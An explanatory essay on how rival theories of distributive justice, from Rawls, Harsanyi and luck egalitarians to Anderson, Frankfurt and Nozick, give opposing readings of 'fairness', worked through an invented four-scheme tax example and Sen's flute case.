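# Fairness as a word for opposed political theories: redistribution, entitlement and market desert

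## What do people disagree about when they call the same tax fair and unfair?

Fairness is a standard for judging how a group divides benefits and burdens among its members, and how it decides on the division. The benefits may be incomes, jobs or scarce medicines; the burdens are often taxes. People who want to tax high earners more heavily say that fairness requires it, and people who want to leave market earnings alone say the same of their own position. Philosophers call this question distributive justice and have developed several competing theories about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists, among others, strict equality, a principle that favors the worst off, principles of desert (people should get what they merit) and libertarian principles (people may keep what they rightfully came by).

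In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben work equal hours, but buyers pay much more for Ana's work. A government official must choose one of four tax schemes. Higher taxes shrink the total the two produce, so raising Ben's income lowers Ana's by a larger amount. The figures are invented yearly incomes after taxes and transfers, in thousands of dollars.

| Scheme | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
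| No tax | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Moderate tax | 100 | 55 | 155 |
| High tax | 70 | 65 | 135 |
| Equal incomes | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Four citizens, all of whom accept these figures, send the official the same message: choose the fair scheme. They mean four different schemes.

One citizen wants no tax and holds the entitlement theory of the American philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a holding is just if people acquired and transferred it without violating anyone's rights, whatever distribution results. Another wants the largest total income that leaves nobody below 50, and so picks the moderate tax. Having no tax would produce more but leave Ben at 40. A third wants the high tax and follows the difference principle of John Rawls, Nozick's colleague at Harvard, under which inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. The high tax gives Ben 65, the most that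 the poorer of the two gets under any scheme. The fourth thinks everyone should have the same income and picks the scheme that gives Ana and Ben 60 each, although both would have more under the high tax.

The four rules draw on different parts of the table. Strict equality compares Ana's income with Ben's within each row, while the difference principle compares Ben's incomes down the column (40, 55, 65, 60). So two citizens who both favor heavy redistribution (moving income or wealth from some people to others through taxes and transfers) can disagree about the last step, where Ana loses another 10 and Ben loses 5. The rule with a floor compares each income with a fixed line. Three of the four schemes keep both people above 50, so a floor alone would not be enough to choose among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* says that every principle requiring only "enough" needs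 a supplement to deal with the surplus. Here the supplement is to make the total as large as possible.

Under entitlement theory, fairness doesn't depend on these numbers. The citizen who holds the theory supports the no-tax row, but he would object to the same row if Ana had obtained her 120 by fraud. Someone who cared only about the total would also choose no tax, but for a different reason, which is that 160 is the highest sum. The two would disagree about a tax that raised output, for instance by paying for a road.

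Real disputes are harder to sort out because people also disagree about what a tax would do. California's November 2026 ballot included a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires. An article supporting it on the website of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) presented it as asking billionaires for "something more like a fair share" of their wealth. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it. According to California Insider, his spokesperson said that he wanted the wealthiest Americans to pay "their fair share" but that this measure would take money from schools and clinics. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, similarly argued in Time (2026) that everybody should pay a fair share, but that a national measure would be better because people can leave a state.

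Judging by these remarks, the three may share a standard of fairness and disagree only about whether the rich would move away and how much the tax would raise. But a follower of Nozick could oppose the tax even if every billionaire stayed and the schools got every dollar. People in all of these positions can use the phrase "fair share," so a listener cannot tell from it whether they disagree about the tax's effects or about standards of fairness. In the example of Ana and Ben, incomes are stipulated so that only the disagreement about standards remains.

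### Three children and one flute

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute, and you have to decide who gets it. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no toys. Carla spent months making the flute, and had just finished when the others tried to take it. The children agree on these facts. Sen suggests that if you heard only one of them, you would find that child's case strong.

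An economic egalitarian, who wants to narrow the gaps in people's means, will side with Bob, and a libertarian will side with Carla. The utilitarian, who judges by total happiness, has the hardest choice. Anne would probably get the most pleasure from the flute, but Bob has so little that his gain might be even larger. Letting makers keep what they make also encourages people to make things. This gives the utilitarian some reason to favor Carla, but only as long as the incentive works, while the libertarian would favor her regardless. Sen adds that many Marxists would join the libertarian, since they too believe in a right to the fruits of one's labor, although Marx himself came to prefer distribution according to need.

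Sen's flute example makes clearer than the tax schemes do that people could disagree about fairness even if none of them were self-interested. Each child wants the flute, but each also offers a reason that a stranger with nothing to gain could accept. Sen concludes that there may be no perfectly just arrangement on which impartial people would agree. In a talk of the same title at the Carnegie Council in New York, Sen (2009) applied this to taxes, saying that considerations of justice may not be able to settle whether a top rate of 40 percent is more just than one of 41. He thought people could still agree to remove wrongs such as slavery and torture without first agreeing on an ideal.

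The example shows that each claim has some force more convincingly than it shows that none of them wins. A libertarian can reply that Anne's skill and Bob's poverty seem like strong claims only until we learn that Carla owns the flute, and that they are then reasons for her to be generous. An egalitarian can similarly reply that the other children's claims seem strong only until we learn that Bob started with nothing. Sen expects such replies, and says that each theorist will find the right answer obvious. He also admits that the case is simpler than most of economic life, because Carla made the flute alone. Incomes like Ana's usually depend on other people's work and on machines and land, so it is much harder to say who produced what.

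### Fair shares and fair procedures

So far the talk has been mostly of shares. People also call procedures fair, and the two judgments can come apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three cases that Rawls distinguished:

- A coin toss decides which team starts a game. Neither team has a prior claim to start, so the result is fair only because the toss was.
- One person cuts a cake and takes the last slice. Here we know beforehand what a fair result is (equal slices), and the procedure secures it, because the cutter has every reason to cut evenly.
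- Sometimes we know what the right result would be, but no procedure guarantees it. A criminal trial is the usual example: a properly run trial can still convict an innocent person.

Entitlement theory judges incomes somewhat as we judge the coin toss at the start of a game, by how they came about. Nozick called it a historical theory because the justice of a distribution depends on whether people got what they have by legitimate means, such as contract or gift, from others who were entitled to it, back to a just first acquisition. The other three citizens judge the result, so they can read their answers off the table, but the entitlement theorist has to ask where the 120 came from.

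A further procedural question, about the official rather than Ana's earnings, is who gets to choose among the four schemes and how. In *Fairness in five minutes*, a short talk for randomly invited citizens at a European Union conference, Ingrid Robeyns (2021) listed the fairness of decision-making separately from the division of benefits and of burdens. Ana might think the high tax gives her an unfair share and still accept that a properly held vote chose it fairly. Ben might think the moderate tax is fair but resent that the official imposed it without a hearing. Social psychologists have found that people often care more about whether an institution treats them fairly than about how they fare in the end.

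Even specialists use the word on both sides of this line. In 1972, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in The New York Review of Books that unfairness was a wrongful division of benefits and burdens, or of praise and blame. But in *Law's Empire* (1986), according to *Justice and Fairness in Law's Empire* (1993), he used justice to mean the right distribution of goods and opportunities, and fairness to mean the right distribution of influence over political decisions. In the later usage, whether to choose 100 and 55 or 70 and 65 is a question of justice, and fairness concerns only who has a say in the choice. When Robeyns put the talk online, the first reader to comment wanted a simpler account of fairness, in which people play by the rules, take turns and have no favorites. Robeyns answered that political philosophers mean something else by the concept.

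### Equality, justice and impartiality

Equality is the easiest of the neighboring ideas to separate from fairness. The gap between Ana and Ben is 80 with no tax, 45 under the moderate tax, 5 under the high tax and zero under equal incomes. All four citizens will get these same figures by subtraction, but they disagree about whether a smaller gap is fairer. Limiting inequality was only one of the four principles of fairness Robeyns named. The others were non-discrimination, meeting basic needs, and rewarding talent and effort. She told the citizens that rewarding merit conflicts with meeting needs and limiting inequality, and that they would have to strike a balance themselves.

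Justice is closer in meaning to fairness, and in arguments about income most people use the two words interchangeably. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 1958) opens by saying that they are different concepts and that fairness is the fundamental idea in justice. Rawls later built a theory on this relation in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971. He imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents or luck. He uses fairness to describe the situation in which they choose and justice to describe the principles they would choose there. Rawls warns that the name "justice as fairness" does not equate the two, just as "poetry as metaphor" does not equate poetry with metaphor.

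Justice also includes duties that don't depend on fair shares. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must give it back, even if Alice is richer than she deserves to be and a third person needs a computer more. We can usually force people to do what justice requires, but nobody can rightfully force a parent to divide presents fairly among the children. These differences matter little for the choice between the four schemes. A theory of distributive justice is, in effect, an attempt to specify what the citizen who writes "choose the fair scheme" ought to mean.

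That leaves impartiality, which many people take to be the core of fairness. In its simplest form, it requires that we treat like cases alike and do not favor anyone for being who they are. All four rules pass this test. If Ben had been the high earner and Ana the low one, every citizen would choose the same row as before, with the names exchanged. Impartiality in this sense rules out an official who picks whatever suits his friend Ana, but it doesn't determine which scheme an honest official should pick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* distinguishes this broad, formal notion from moral impartiality, which is substantive and disputed. The dispute arises over family, for example. In Prospect's *The philosophical meaning of equality* (2023), the philosopher Julian Baggini observes that many people regard the right to favor one's own children as so basic that it justifies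 the inequalities that inheritance creates. For them, a fair society allows some partiality.

### One instruction, four readings

Philosophers distinguish the *concept* of fairness from *conceptions* of it. The concept is the general idea that users of the word share. It might be something like Rawls's formula for justice, which requires a proper balance between competing claims and no arbitrary distinctions between persons. A conception is one worked-out view of what the concept requires. If the four citizens do share a concept, they hold four conceptions of it.

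Anyone who writes instructions has to decide whether to give a concept or a conception. In 1972, Dworkin gave the example of a parent who tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has examples in mind but doesn't mean the instruction to cover only those, and may later admit that one of them was wrong. This parent has appealed to the concept of fairness, and the children must work out a conception of it, which they can get wrong. A parent who tells them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics has given them a conception, which is a different kind of instruction and not just a more detailed one. An official told to "choose the fair scheme" is in the position of the first parent's children. He can pick any of the four rows in good faith, and Ana's income will be 120 or 60 depending on a view that the instruction didn't contain. A vote has the same problem,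 because all four citizens agree that the official should choose the fair scheme, but each votes for a different one.

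## Why do some theories say fairness requires redistribution?

With no tax, Ana has 120 and Ben has 40. Three of the four citizens want the official to change this, but they disagree about how much to redistribute. The moderate tax costs Ana 20 and gives Ben 15. The high tax costs her 50 and gives him 25, while equal incomes cost her 60 and give him only 20. Anyone who defends redistribution has to explain why Ana should give up anything and why the official should stop at one row of the table rather than the next. Rawls tried to answer both questions, and many later theories began as criticisms of his answers.

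### Rawls's argument

Rawls sees society as a cooperative venture. People do better together than they would alone, but each prefers a larger share of the gains, so they need principles for dividing them. But people tend to favor principles that suit them. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose counting taxes for welfare as unjust. If he knew he was poor, he would most likely propose the opposite.

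Rawls's first premise is that fair principles are the ones people would agree on if they didn't know their own class, talents, race, sex or religion, or what they want from life. He calls this situation the original position, and what hides these facts the veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people there do know general facts about economics and psychology, and they know they will need what Rawls calls primary goods. These are rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Each person wants a good supply of them and doesn't mind if others have more.

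No society ever made such an agreement, and Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract binds nobody. Rawls meant the thought experiment to show what follows from convictions we already have, such as that being rich gives nobody a better claim to write the rules. He didn't think the hypothetical contract created new obligations.

The second premise is that talents and starting points are morally arbitrary. Rawls begins with a country that has abolished legal privilege, so that anyone may apply for any job. Children of rich parents will still do better there, because they have had better schools and more help. Many people find this unfair and want equally able children to have equal chances. But even if those chances were perfectly equal, incomes would depend largely on natural ability, and a child does no more to earn a talent than to earn rich parents. Rawls thought that anyone troubled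 by one kind of luck would, on reflection, be troubled by the other. He added that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a happy family.

If this is right, Ana cannot cite her talent as a reason for having 120. There may be other reasons for paying her more than Ben, so it doesn't follow that their incomes must be equal. It also doesn't obviously follow that Ben has a claim on her earnings. Someone can grant that Ana did nothing to deserve her talent and still believe, as Nozick did, that what she earns with it is hers.

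In the third step, people behind the veil make their choice. Nobody has grounds to demand more than an equal share or any reason to accept less, so equality is the natural place to start. But higher pay can cover the cost of training and encourage people to take on demanding work, which may increase what everyone gets. If it does, people who don't envy each other would be foolish to refuse it. From this reasoning, which underlies the difference principle, Rawls concludes that inequalities are acceptable if they bring compensating benefits for everyone, "and in particular for the least advantaged members of society."

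In the example, the official starts with equal incomes of 60. Moving to the high tax gives Ana 10 more and Ben 5 more. Rawls would accept the resulting gap because Ben is better off than he was with equal incomes. Moving to the moderate tax would give Ana another 30 but take 10 from Ben, so the official stops at the high tax. Rawls also puts two requirements, which the table doesn't show, ahead of raising Ben's income. Equal basic liberties come first and fair equality of opportunity comes second, so the official could not raise Ben's income by taking away his vote.

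Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's main economic institutions, and it compares the prospects of whole groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* reports that he first identified the worst-off group as unskilled workers, or as people with less than about half the median income. He later stressed that members of this group do their share of the work. Those who can work but refuse "must somehow support themselves," and the needs of people with severe disabilities fall under separate principles, which he left largely unspecified. He also doubted that taxes and transfers alone would be enough. He thought the principle probably ruled out even the capitalist welfare state, and favored either market socialism or an economy in which ownership of productive wealth is widespread from the start.

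### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and drawn a different conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975), he imagines someone who must choose between social systems and has the same chance, 1/n, of ending up as each of the n people in the chosen system. A rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which here equals the average welfare of the n people, and so picks the system where that average is highest.

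If welfare rose in step with income, this rule would favor no tax, since the average incomes under the four schemes are 80, 77.5, 67.5 and 60. But an extra thousand dollars usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, the best scheme is the one with the highest product of the two incomes. The products are 4,800 with no tax, 5,500 under the moderate tax, 4,550 under the high tax and 3,600 under equal incomes, so the chooser picks the moderate tax. On this assumption, Harsanyi would also redistribute, though less than Rawls, and only because the money does more good for Ben.

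Harsanyi attributes Rawls's different answer to his decision rule. Rawls has people in the original position follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose you live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. Because the plane might crash, under maximin you would have to stay in New York, however small the risk. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle gives equally bad results when it guides the distribution of benefits. He imagines a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, Harsanyi says, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other patient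 would gain far more.

The medical case is a weaker criticism of Rawls than the plane case, because he did not offer the difference principle as a rule for dividing medicine between two patients. He also agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule for making decisions. He thought it was reasonable when the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He argued that a choice between his principles and average utility meets all three conditions. The parties choose once, for life, and a society that maximizes average welfare might sacrifice some people's livelihoods or freedoms, such as freedom of religion, so refusing that gamble isn't necessarily timid.

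Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid probabilities. If you had to choose between winning $100 if a candidate wins and winning $100 if the candidate loses, your choice would show which outcome you thought at least as likely as the other. Someone who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that. But Rawls came to treat the condition about probabilities as the least important of the three. He thought people should not accept even a known 1 in 100 chance of losing all their rights in exchange for a somewhat higher income.

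So the argument is strongest when something terrible could happen to the losers, and in the table nothing does. Ben has 55 under the moderate tax. If he can live on that, and his rights and opportunities are secure, the third condition fails and maximin gives nobody a reason to insist on 65. Rawls eventually accepted that maximin alone could not defeat what he called restricted utility, the view that we should maximize average welfare once everyone has their basic rights and a decent minimum. This is close to the view of the citizen who wants the largest total that leaves nobody below 50. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974), he had already said that maximin as a standard of fair distribution was "very different" from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and promised to defend the first without the second.

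His later defense relies on reciprocity. Moving from equal incomes to the high tax benefits both Ana and Ben. Lowering the tax below that rate benefits Ana at the expense of Ben, who already has less, and people who care about reciprocity will agree not to do it. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, a draft paper for a colloquium at New York University, Otsuka (2025) argues that this depends on the order in which we compare the options. Suppose a fifth scheme gives Ana 90 and Ben 62. Both have more than under equal incomes, so it passes the same test as the high tax. It looks exploitative only if we consider the high tax first, because Ben's income then falls from 65 to 62. If we consider the fifth scheme first, moving to the high tax takes 20 from Ana to give Ben 3. Since the options are different tax rates, Otsuka sees no reason to consider the higher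 rates first. He accepts the difference principle, but thinks the argument for it must consider whether particular people are worse off than they could have been.

Rawls also made a psychological argument against restricted utility. He expected the poorest people to resent their losses, lose self-respect and withdraw from politics, because they would know that society was letting them fall behind so that richer people could have more. This is a plausible worry about an underclass in a rich country, but it is harder to believe that these reactions would depend on whether Ben has 55 or 65.

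Philosophers still disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Johan Gustafsson argues that they would reject Rawls's principle even if they had no probabilities to work with. A reply, *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, objects that his examples depend on the false assumption that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) doubts that this is a technical question. On his reading, Rawls designed the original position to model reciprocity, whereas Harsanyi designed his version to model an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. If so, decision theory cannot settle which design to use, because each already contains a view of fairness.

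### Choice and luck

Under the difference principle, it matters little why people are badly off. Suppose Ben could do Ana's work but prefers a pleasanter job with the same hours. Many people who would gladly help Ben if he were unlucky will wonder why Ana should give up 50 for him when he chose the pleasanter job. Luck egalitarians try to account for that reaction in their theory. They hold that inequalities are fair if they result from people's choices and unfair if they result from unchosen luck. They cannot judge which scheme is fair from the table of incomes alone, because they first need to know why buyers pay Ana more and whether Ben could have done the same work.

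Dworkin supplied much of the framework for luck egalitarianism in 1981, although he later rejected the label. He distinguished option luck, the outcome of deliberate gambles, from brute luck, the outcome of risks that nobody chose to run. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, and someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. A driver who speeds for fun, declines to buy insurance and loses the use of his legs in a crash may need the same wheelchair and care as a woman who has been unable to walk since birth. For a luck egalitarian, fairness requires others to help pay for her care but not for his.

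Suppose another driver took the same risk as the injured driver and got home safely. Both made the same choice, so the difference between them is luck. Dworkin would call it option luck and leave the injured driver to bear the loss. Other luck egalitarians would make all reckless drivers share the costs of those who crash. Both sides agree that careful people owe the injured driver nothing.

It is hard to decide how much to pay the woman who was born disabled. Some disabilities are so severe that no amount of money would make up for them, and a society that kept trying would have nothing left for anyone else. Dworkin's solution was to imagine that everyone had equal wealth and the same risk of being disabled, and to ask how much insurance people would typically buy. Taxes then serve as the premiums, and people with disabilities receive the payout.

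Dworkin treated low earning power in the same way. Behind a thinner veil, Ana and Ben would know their tastes and ambitions but not what their talents would earn, and they could insure against earning little. He thought that few people would insure for a very high income, because the premium would be enormous and anyone who turned out to have the talent would have to work at the best-paid job available just to pay it. People would buy more modest coverage. So Ben would get something from Ana, but the argument doesn't guarantee him the 65 he would have under the difference principle.

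G. A. Cohen, a philosopher at Oxford, thought Dworkin was wrong about which disadvantages people are responsible for. In 1989 he gave the example of Paul, who loves photography, which is expensive, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing. Dworkin would not compensate Paul, because he held that people are responsible for the preferences they identify with, even if they didn't choose them. Cohen thought the answer should depend on whether Paul could have avoided having an expensive taste. If he couldn't, he has bad luck just as Ben does, and fairness requires compensating him.

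A harder problem for luck egalitarians is deciding how much people choose. If Rawls was right that the willingness to make an effort depends on upbringing, then Ben's preference for a pleasant job and the driver's recklessness might also be luck. Cohen accepted that his view could leave egalitarians facing the question of free will. Luck egalitarians will favor nearly equal incomes if they believe people choose very little, but may accept much of the market's distribution if they believe people choose a great deal.

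### Equality of standing

In 1999, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who gave luck egalitarianism its name, attacked it as harsh to some people and insulting to others. She imagined an uninsured driver who causes an accident by making an illegal turn. The ambulance crew learns that he was at fault and leaves him to die. Anderson thought that luck egalitarians could not explain why this was unjust. She also objected that they would help a woman born disabled on the grounds that her life was worse than other people's, so that to get the money she would have to accept an official judgment that she was inferior.

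Luck egalitarians can reply that fairness isn't the only thing that matters, and that common humanity requires the crew to save the driver, perhaps billing him afterwards. They can also make insurance compulsory, so that nobody can make his mistake of going uninsured. On disability, they can reply that a society can pay for wheelchairs and ramps without pitying anyone. These replies make the policy less harsh, but they don't fully answer Anderson, who thought that the driver was entitled to help as an equal citizen and should not have to depend on other people's kindness.

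Anderson's own theory begins with how people treat each other. She argued that egalitarians should want a society without domination or inherited rank, in which people can look each other in the eye. Philosophers call this relational equality, in contrast to distributive equality, which concerns who has how much. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness*, illustrates the difference with stereotypes. A stereotype can mark a group as inferior without taking any money or opportunities from its members, so a purely distributive account of equality cannot explain why it is wrong. Kong explains that Anderson is concerned with stable systems that rank whole groups, not with a single act of discrimination against somebody for having green eyes.

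Equal standing in Anderson's sense still takes money, because it requires that everyone have, throughout their lives, whatever they need to function as a human being, a worker and a citizen. That includes medical care for the reckless driver, and accessible streets and workplaces for the woman in the wheelchair. Beyond this, Anderson did not object in principle to unequal incomes. Applying her view to Ana and Ben, the official would ask whether Ana can use her extra money to buy political influence or control Ben's life. If the law prevents that, and Ben can participate fully in society on 55, Anderson's theory gives him no further claim to the 65 that Rawls would secure for him.

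### Need and having enough

People also support transfers simply because somebody needs something, regardless of how incomes compare. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an income of 60, but Ben has a kidney disease and his treatment costs 20 a year. He has 40 left for everything else, while Ana has 60. Under a principle of need, the official should pay for the treatment, even if Ben were richer than Ana but still could not afford it. It also makes no difference whether the disease is hereditary or the result of drinking, which is why luck egalitarians regard need as at best part of what fairness requires.

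A related view, sufficiency, holds that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, defended it in 1987 with an example in which ten people each need at least five units of medicine to live, but there are only forty units. If they divide the medicine equally, each gets four units and all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people keeps those eight alive. Frankfurt concluded that equality has no moral importance in itself, and that people who object to poverty next to wealth are really objecting to the poverty.

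The view doesn't settle how much to tax until somebody decides how much is enough. One rule that Rawls discussed sets the minimum at a third of the median income. With only two people, the median is halfway between their incomes, which is 80 with no tax. The minimum would then be about 27, and since Ben has 40, the official would not need to tax Ana. The citizen's floor of 50 requires the moderate tax, and a floor of 62 would require the high tax. Rawls thought that a society that relied on such a minimum would never stop arguing about its size, and that the better off would keep trying to lower it. He saw an advantage in the difference principle because it sets the minimum by a definite rule. But he thought meeting basic needs was urgent enough to belong in a constitution, and he left the more demanding difference principle to ordinary legislation.

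Sufficiency has problems near the line. If only total shortfalls matter, giving Ben 1 is urgent when he has 49, but giving him 10 is pointless when he has 50. If the number of people who have enough matters instead, the official should help someone at 49 before someone at 20, because the first person needs less to reach the line. Defenders usually respond by giving more weight to people further below the line, or by adding another principle for everyone above it.

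### When equality leaves everyone with less

The citizen who wants equal incomes would remove the gap of 5 that remains under the high tax, but only by making both Ana and Ben poorer. If inequality is bad in itself, this change is good in one way, even though it is good for nobody. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. In the starkest example, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, because it would remove the inequality between them and the blind.

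Many egalitarians accept that blinding people could be better in one respect, but they think equality is only one value among several, so it could still be a terrible thing to do. Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, also questions the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone. Many people think it is bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even if making the wicked less happy would help nobody. If fairness based on desert can matter without benefiting anyone, fairness based on equality might too.

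This supports the idea that equality has some value, but the citizen's preference depends on a stronger claim. He prefers 60 and 60 all things considered, so he has to believe that closing a gap of 5 is worth Ana losing 10 and Ben losing 5. He could say that income differences damage people's relations as equals, but that is hard to believe of a gap this small.

Parfit's alternative was to give priority to the worse off without valuing equality as such, so that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose for simplicity that each dollar Ben gains counts for a fixed number of Ana's dollars. The moderate tax takes 20 from Ana and gives Ben 15, so it beats no tax if Ben's dollars count for more than about 1.3 times as much as hers. Moving from the moderate tax to the high tax takes another 30 from Ana and gives Ben another 10, so his dollars would have to count for more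 than three times as much. But no weight favors equal incomes over the high tax, because both Ana and Ben would have less.

Utilitarians and Rawls stand at opposite ends of a range of views about how much priority the worst-off should get. Utilitarians count a gain in welfare equally whoever receives it, while Rawls gives the worst-off group absolute priority, a rule called maximin. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes a standoff in which the argument for maximin is not compelling, but simple addition is only one of many ways to combine people's welfare, and we don't know which is right. Someone who believes in giving priority to the poor can therefore support either the moderate tax or the high one, depending on how much priority they would give.

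Cohen instead questioned the figures. The total falls from 135 under the high tax to 120 under equal incomes because people work less productively when extra effort brings no extra pay. If Ana and Ben kept producing 135 and split it equally, each would have 67.5, which is more than Ben gets under any of the four schemes. Cohen allowed that Ana could fairly ask for more if her work were especially unpleasant. Otherwise, he argued, someone who sincerely believed in the difference principle would not hold out for higher pay and then call the resulting inequality necessary to help Ben.

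Defenders of Rawls reply that the principle applies to institutions, and that once the rules are fair, people may choose their jobs for their own reasons. In *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, Lloyd asks whether Rawls's theory requires good citizens to set self-interest aside when they decide how to work and invest. If it does, Ana has to treat her productivity as partly a question of fairness to Ben. If it doesn't, she can want the extra 10 for herself, and the official has to take her preference as given when he sets the tax.

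## Why do other theories say market outcomes are fair?

Two people can both ask the official for no tax and both think Ana's 120 is fairly hers, but for different reasons. One holds Nozick's entitlement theory and thinks the money is hers because the buyers owned it and chose to give it to her. The other believes in market desert, the view that people deserve what they earn in a competitive market because it reflects what they contribute. Buyers pay three times as much for Ana's work as for Ben's, so on this view she deserves three times his income. People who defend high incomes often use both arguments, but entitlement theory doesn't require Ana to deserve the money, and market desert implies that some incomes are unfair even though people acquired them honestly.

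### Nozick's theory

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) outlines three principles. The principle of acquisition covers how someone comes to own something unowned, such as vacant land. The principle of transfer covers how ownership passes between people, and it allows sales and gifts but not theft or fraud. These two would be enough if nobody did wrong. Because people steal, cheat and enslave others, the theory also needs a principle of rectification for repairing past wrongs.

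An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* shows why Nozick wanted to know the history of a distribution. Three people, A, B and C, could have incomes of 4, 22 and 13; 12, 10 and 9; or 20, 8 and 8. The first option has the highest total, while the second is the most equal and gives the poorest person the most. But suppose A is B's slave in the first option, B and C can force A to work for them one week a month in the second, and A is free only in the third. Anyone who had chosen from the incomes alone would want to reconsider. Rawls would too, because he puts basic liberties ahead of income. The example is therefore a problem for people who look only at incomes, but not for every egalitarian.

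Nozick calls a principle patterned if it makes people's shares depend on some feature, such as their need, effort or moral merit. His own theory isn't patterned, because it allows people to earn wages, win bets, receive gifts or live on a spouse's income, and no single feature explains who ends up with how much. He counts reward by marginal product, the basis of market desert, as a patterned principle. He thinks people in a market usually have good reasons for what they pay one another, but that this doesn't mean everyone deserves what they receive.

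Nozick never stated exactly what makes an acquisition or a transfer just, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious gap because the rest of the theory depends on it. He borrowed one limit from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke: people who take unowned things must not leave others worse off. Nozick seems to have compared people's situation with a world in which all natural resources had stayed in common, and he thought free markets easily passed that test. Cohen, the Oxford egalitarian, objected that the test was too easy to pass. Suppose two people live off common land until one fences all of it and hires the other for slightly more than he had before. Fencing the land passes Nozick's test, even though the second man must now take orders and might have managed the land better himself.

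The history of most property also includes conquest, slavery or fraud. Nozick accepted that rectifying past injustice might require rough payments, funded by taxing groups that probably gained from it and given to groups that probably lost. So his followers can't defend an actual distribution just by showing that last year's sales were voluntary. Ana is entitled to her 120 only if her buyers were entitled to the money they paid her.

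### Wilt Chamberlain's quarters

Nozick's most famous argument is against patterned theories. He asks readers to pick whichever distribution they consider fair and call it D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home ticket. Fans happily drop the quarters into a box with his name on it. A million people come over the season, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick calls this new distribution D2 and asks why it would be unjust.

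His argument that it isn't has five premises:

1. D1 is just, because the reader chose it.
2. If people have just shares, they may spend them as they like, as long as they wrong nobody.
3. The fans freely chose to pay Chamberlain.
4. People who stayed at home still have their fair shares, so they have no complaint.
5. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

If all five are true, D2 is just even though it no longer fits the pattern that made D1 seem fair. Nozick concludes that nobody can maintain a pattern without continually interfering in people's lives, either by stopping them from handing money over or by taking it from whoever received it. He wrote that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults."

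Egalitarians can allow the game, let the fans pay Chamberlain, and tax him afterwards. Nozick challenges them to explain where the right to tax him comes from. A man who stayed at home had no claim on the fans' quarters before the game, and it is hard to see how he acquired one when the fans gave them to Chamberlain.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected the second premise. In a 1975 review, he argued that Nozick had assumed people would own their D1 shares outright, as they would under Nozick's own theory. An egalitarian may attach conditions to the shares, including taxes on what people later do with them. Rawls similarly thought people were entitled to whatever they could earn and keep over their lives under public rules they knew in advance. If those rules include a 70 percent tax on such windfalls, Chamberlain was never entitled to more than $75,000 of the $250,000.

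The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Nozick's behalf that a state can't keep such rules fixed. Tastes and technology change unpredictably, so a government that wants the poorest to have as much as possible will have to keep revising its taxes, sometimes upsetting plans that people made under the old ones. Rawls admitted that some adjustments would always be necessary. But this complaint is milder than Nozick's original one. Parliaments also upset people's plans when they change building or pollution laws, and few people would call that continuous interference in their lives.

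Cohen attacked the fourth premise. His stated aim in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (Cohen, 1995) is to refute Nozick's main argument against socialism. He pointed out that people who stay home keep all their money but can still lose something, because a very rich man may gain power over them. In a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, for example, Chamberlain buys a mine and cuts the miners' wages. Cohen also thought fans who valued equality might refuse to pay if they considered what kind of society their quarters would produce.

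Nozick anticipated this kind of objection. He thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to want to maintain the pattern, know which purchases would upset it, and coordinate with millions of strangers. An egalitarian can reply that these are good reasons to have a tax, since people can then enjoy the game without working out its effects on society. How much tax Cohen's point can justify depends on what the money would buy. His point supports limits on buying political influence or a town's only employer more directly than it supports taking money that Chamberlain would have spent on cars.

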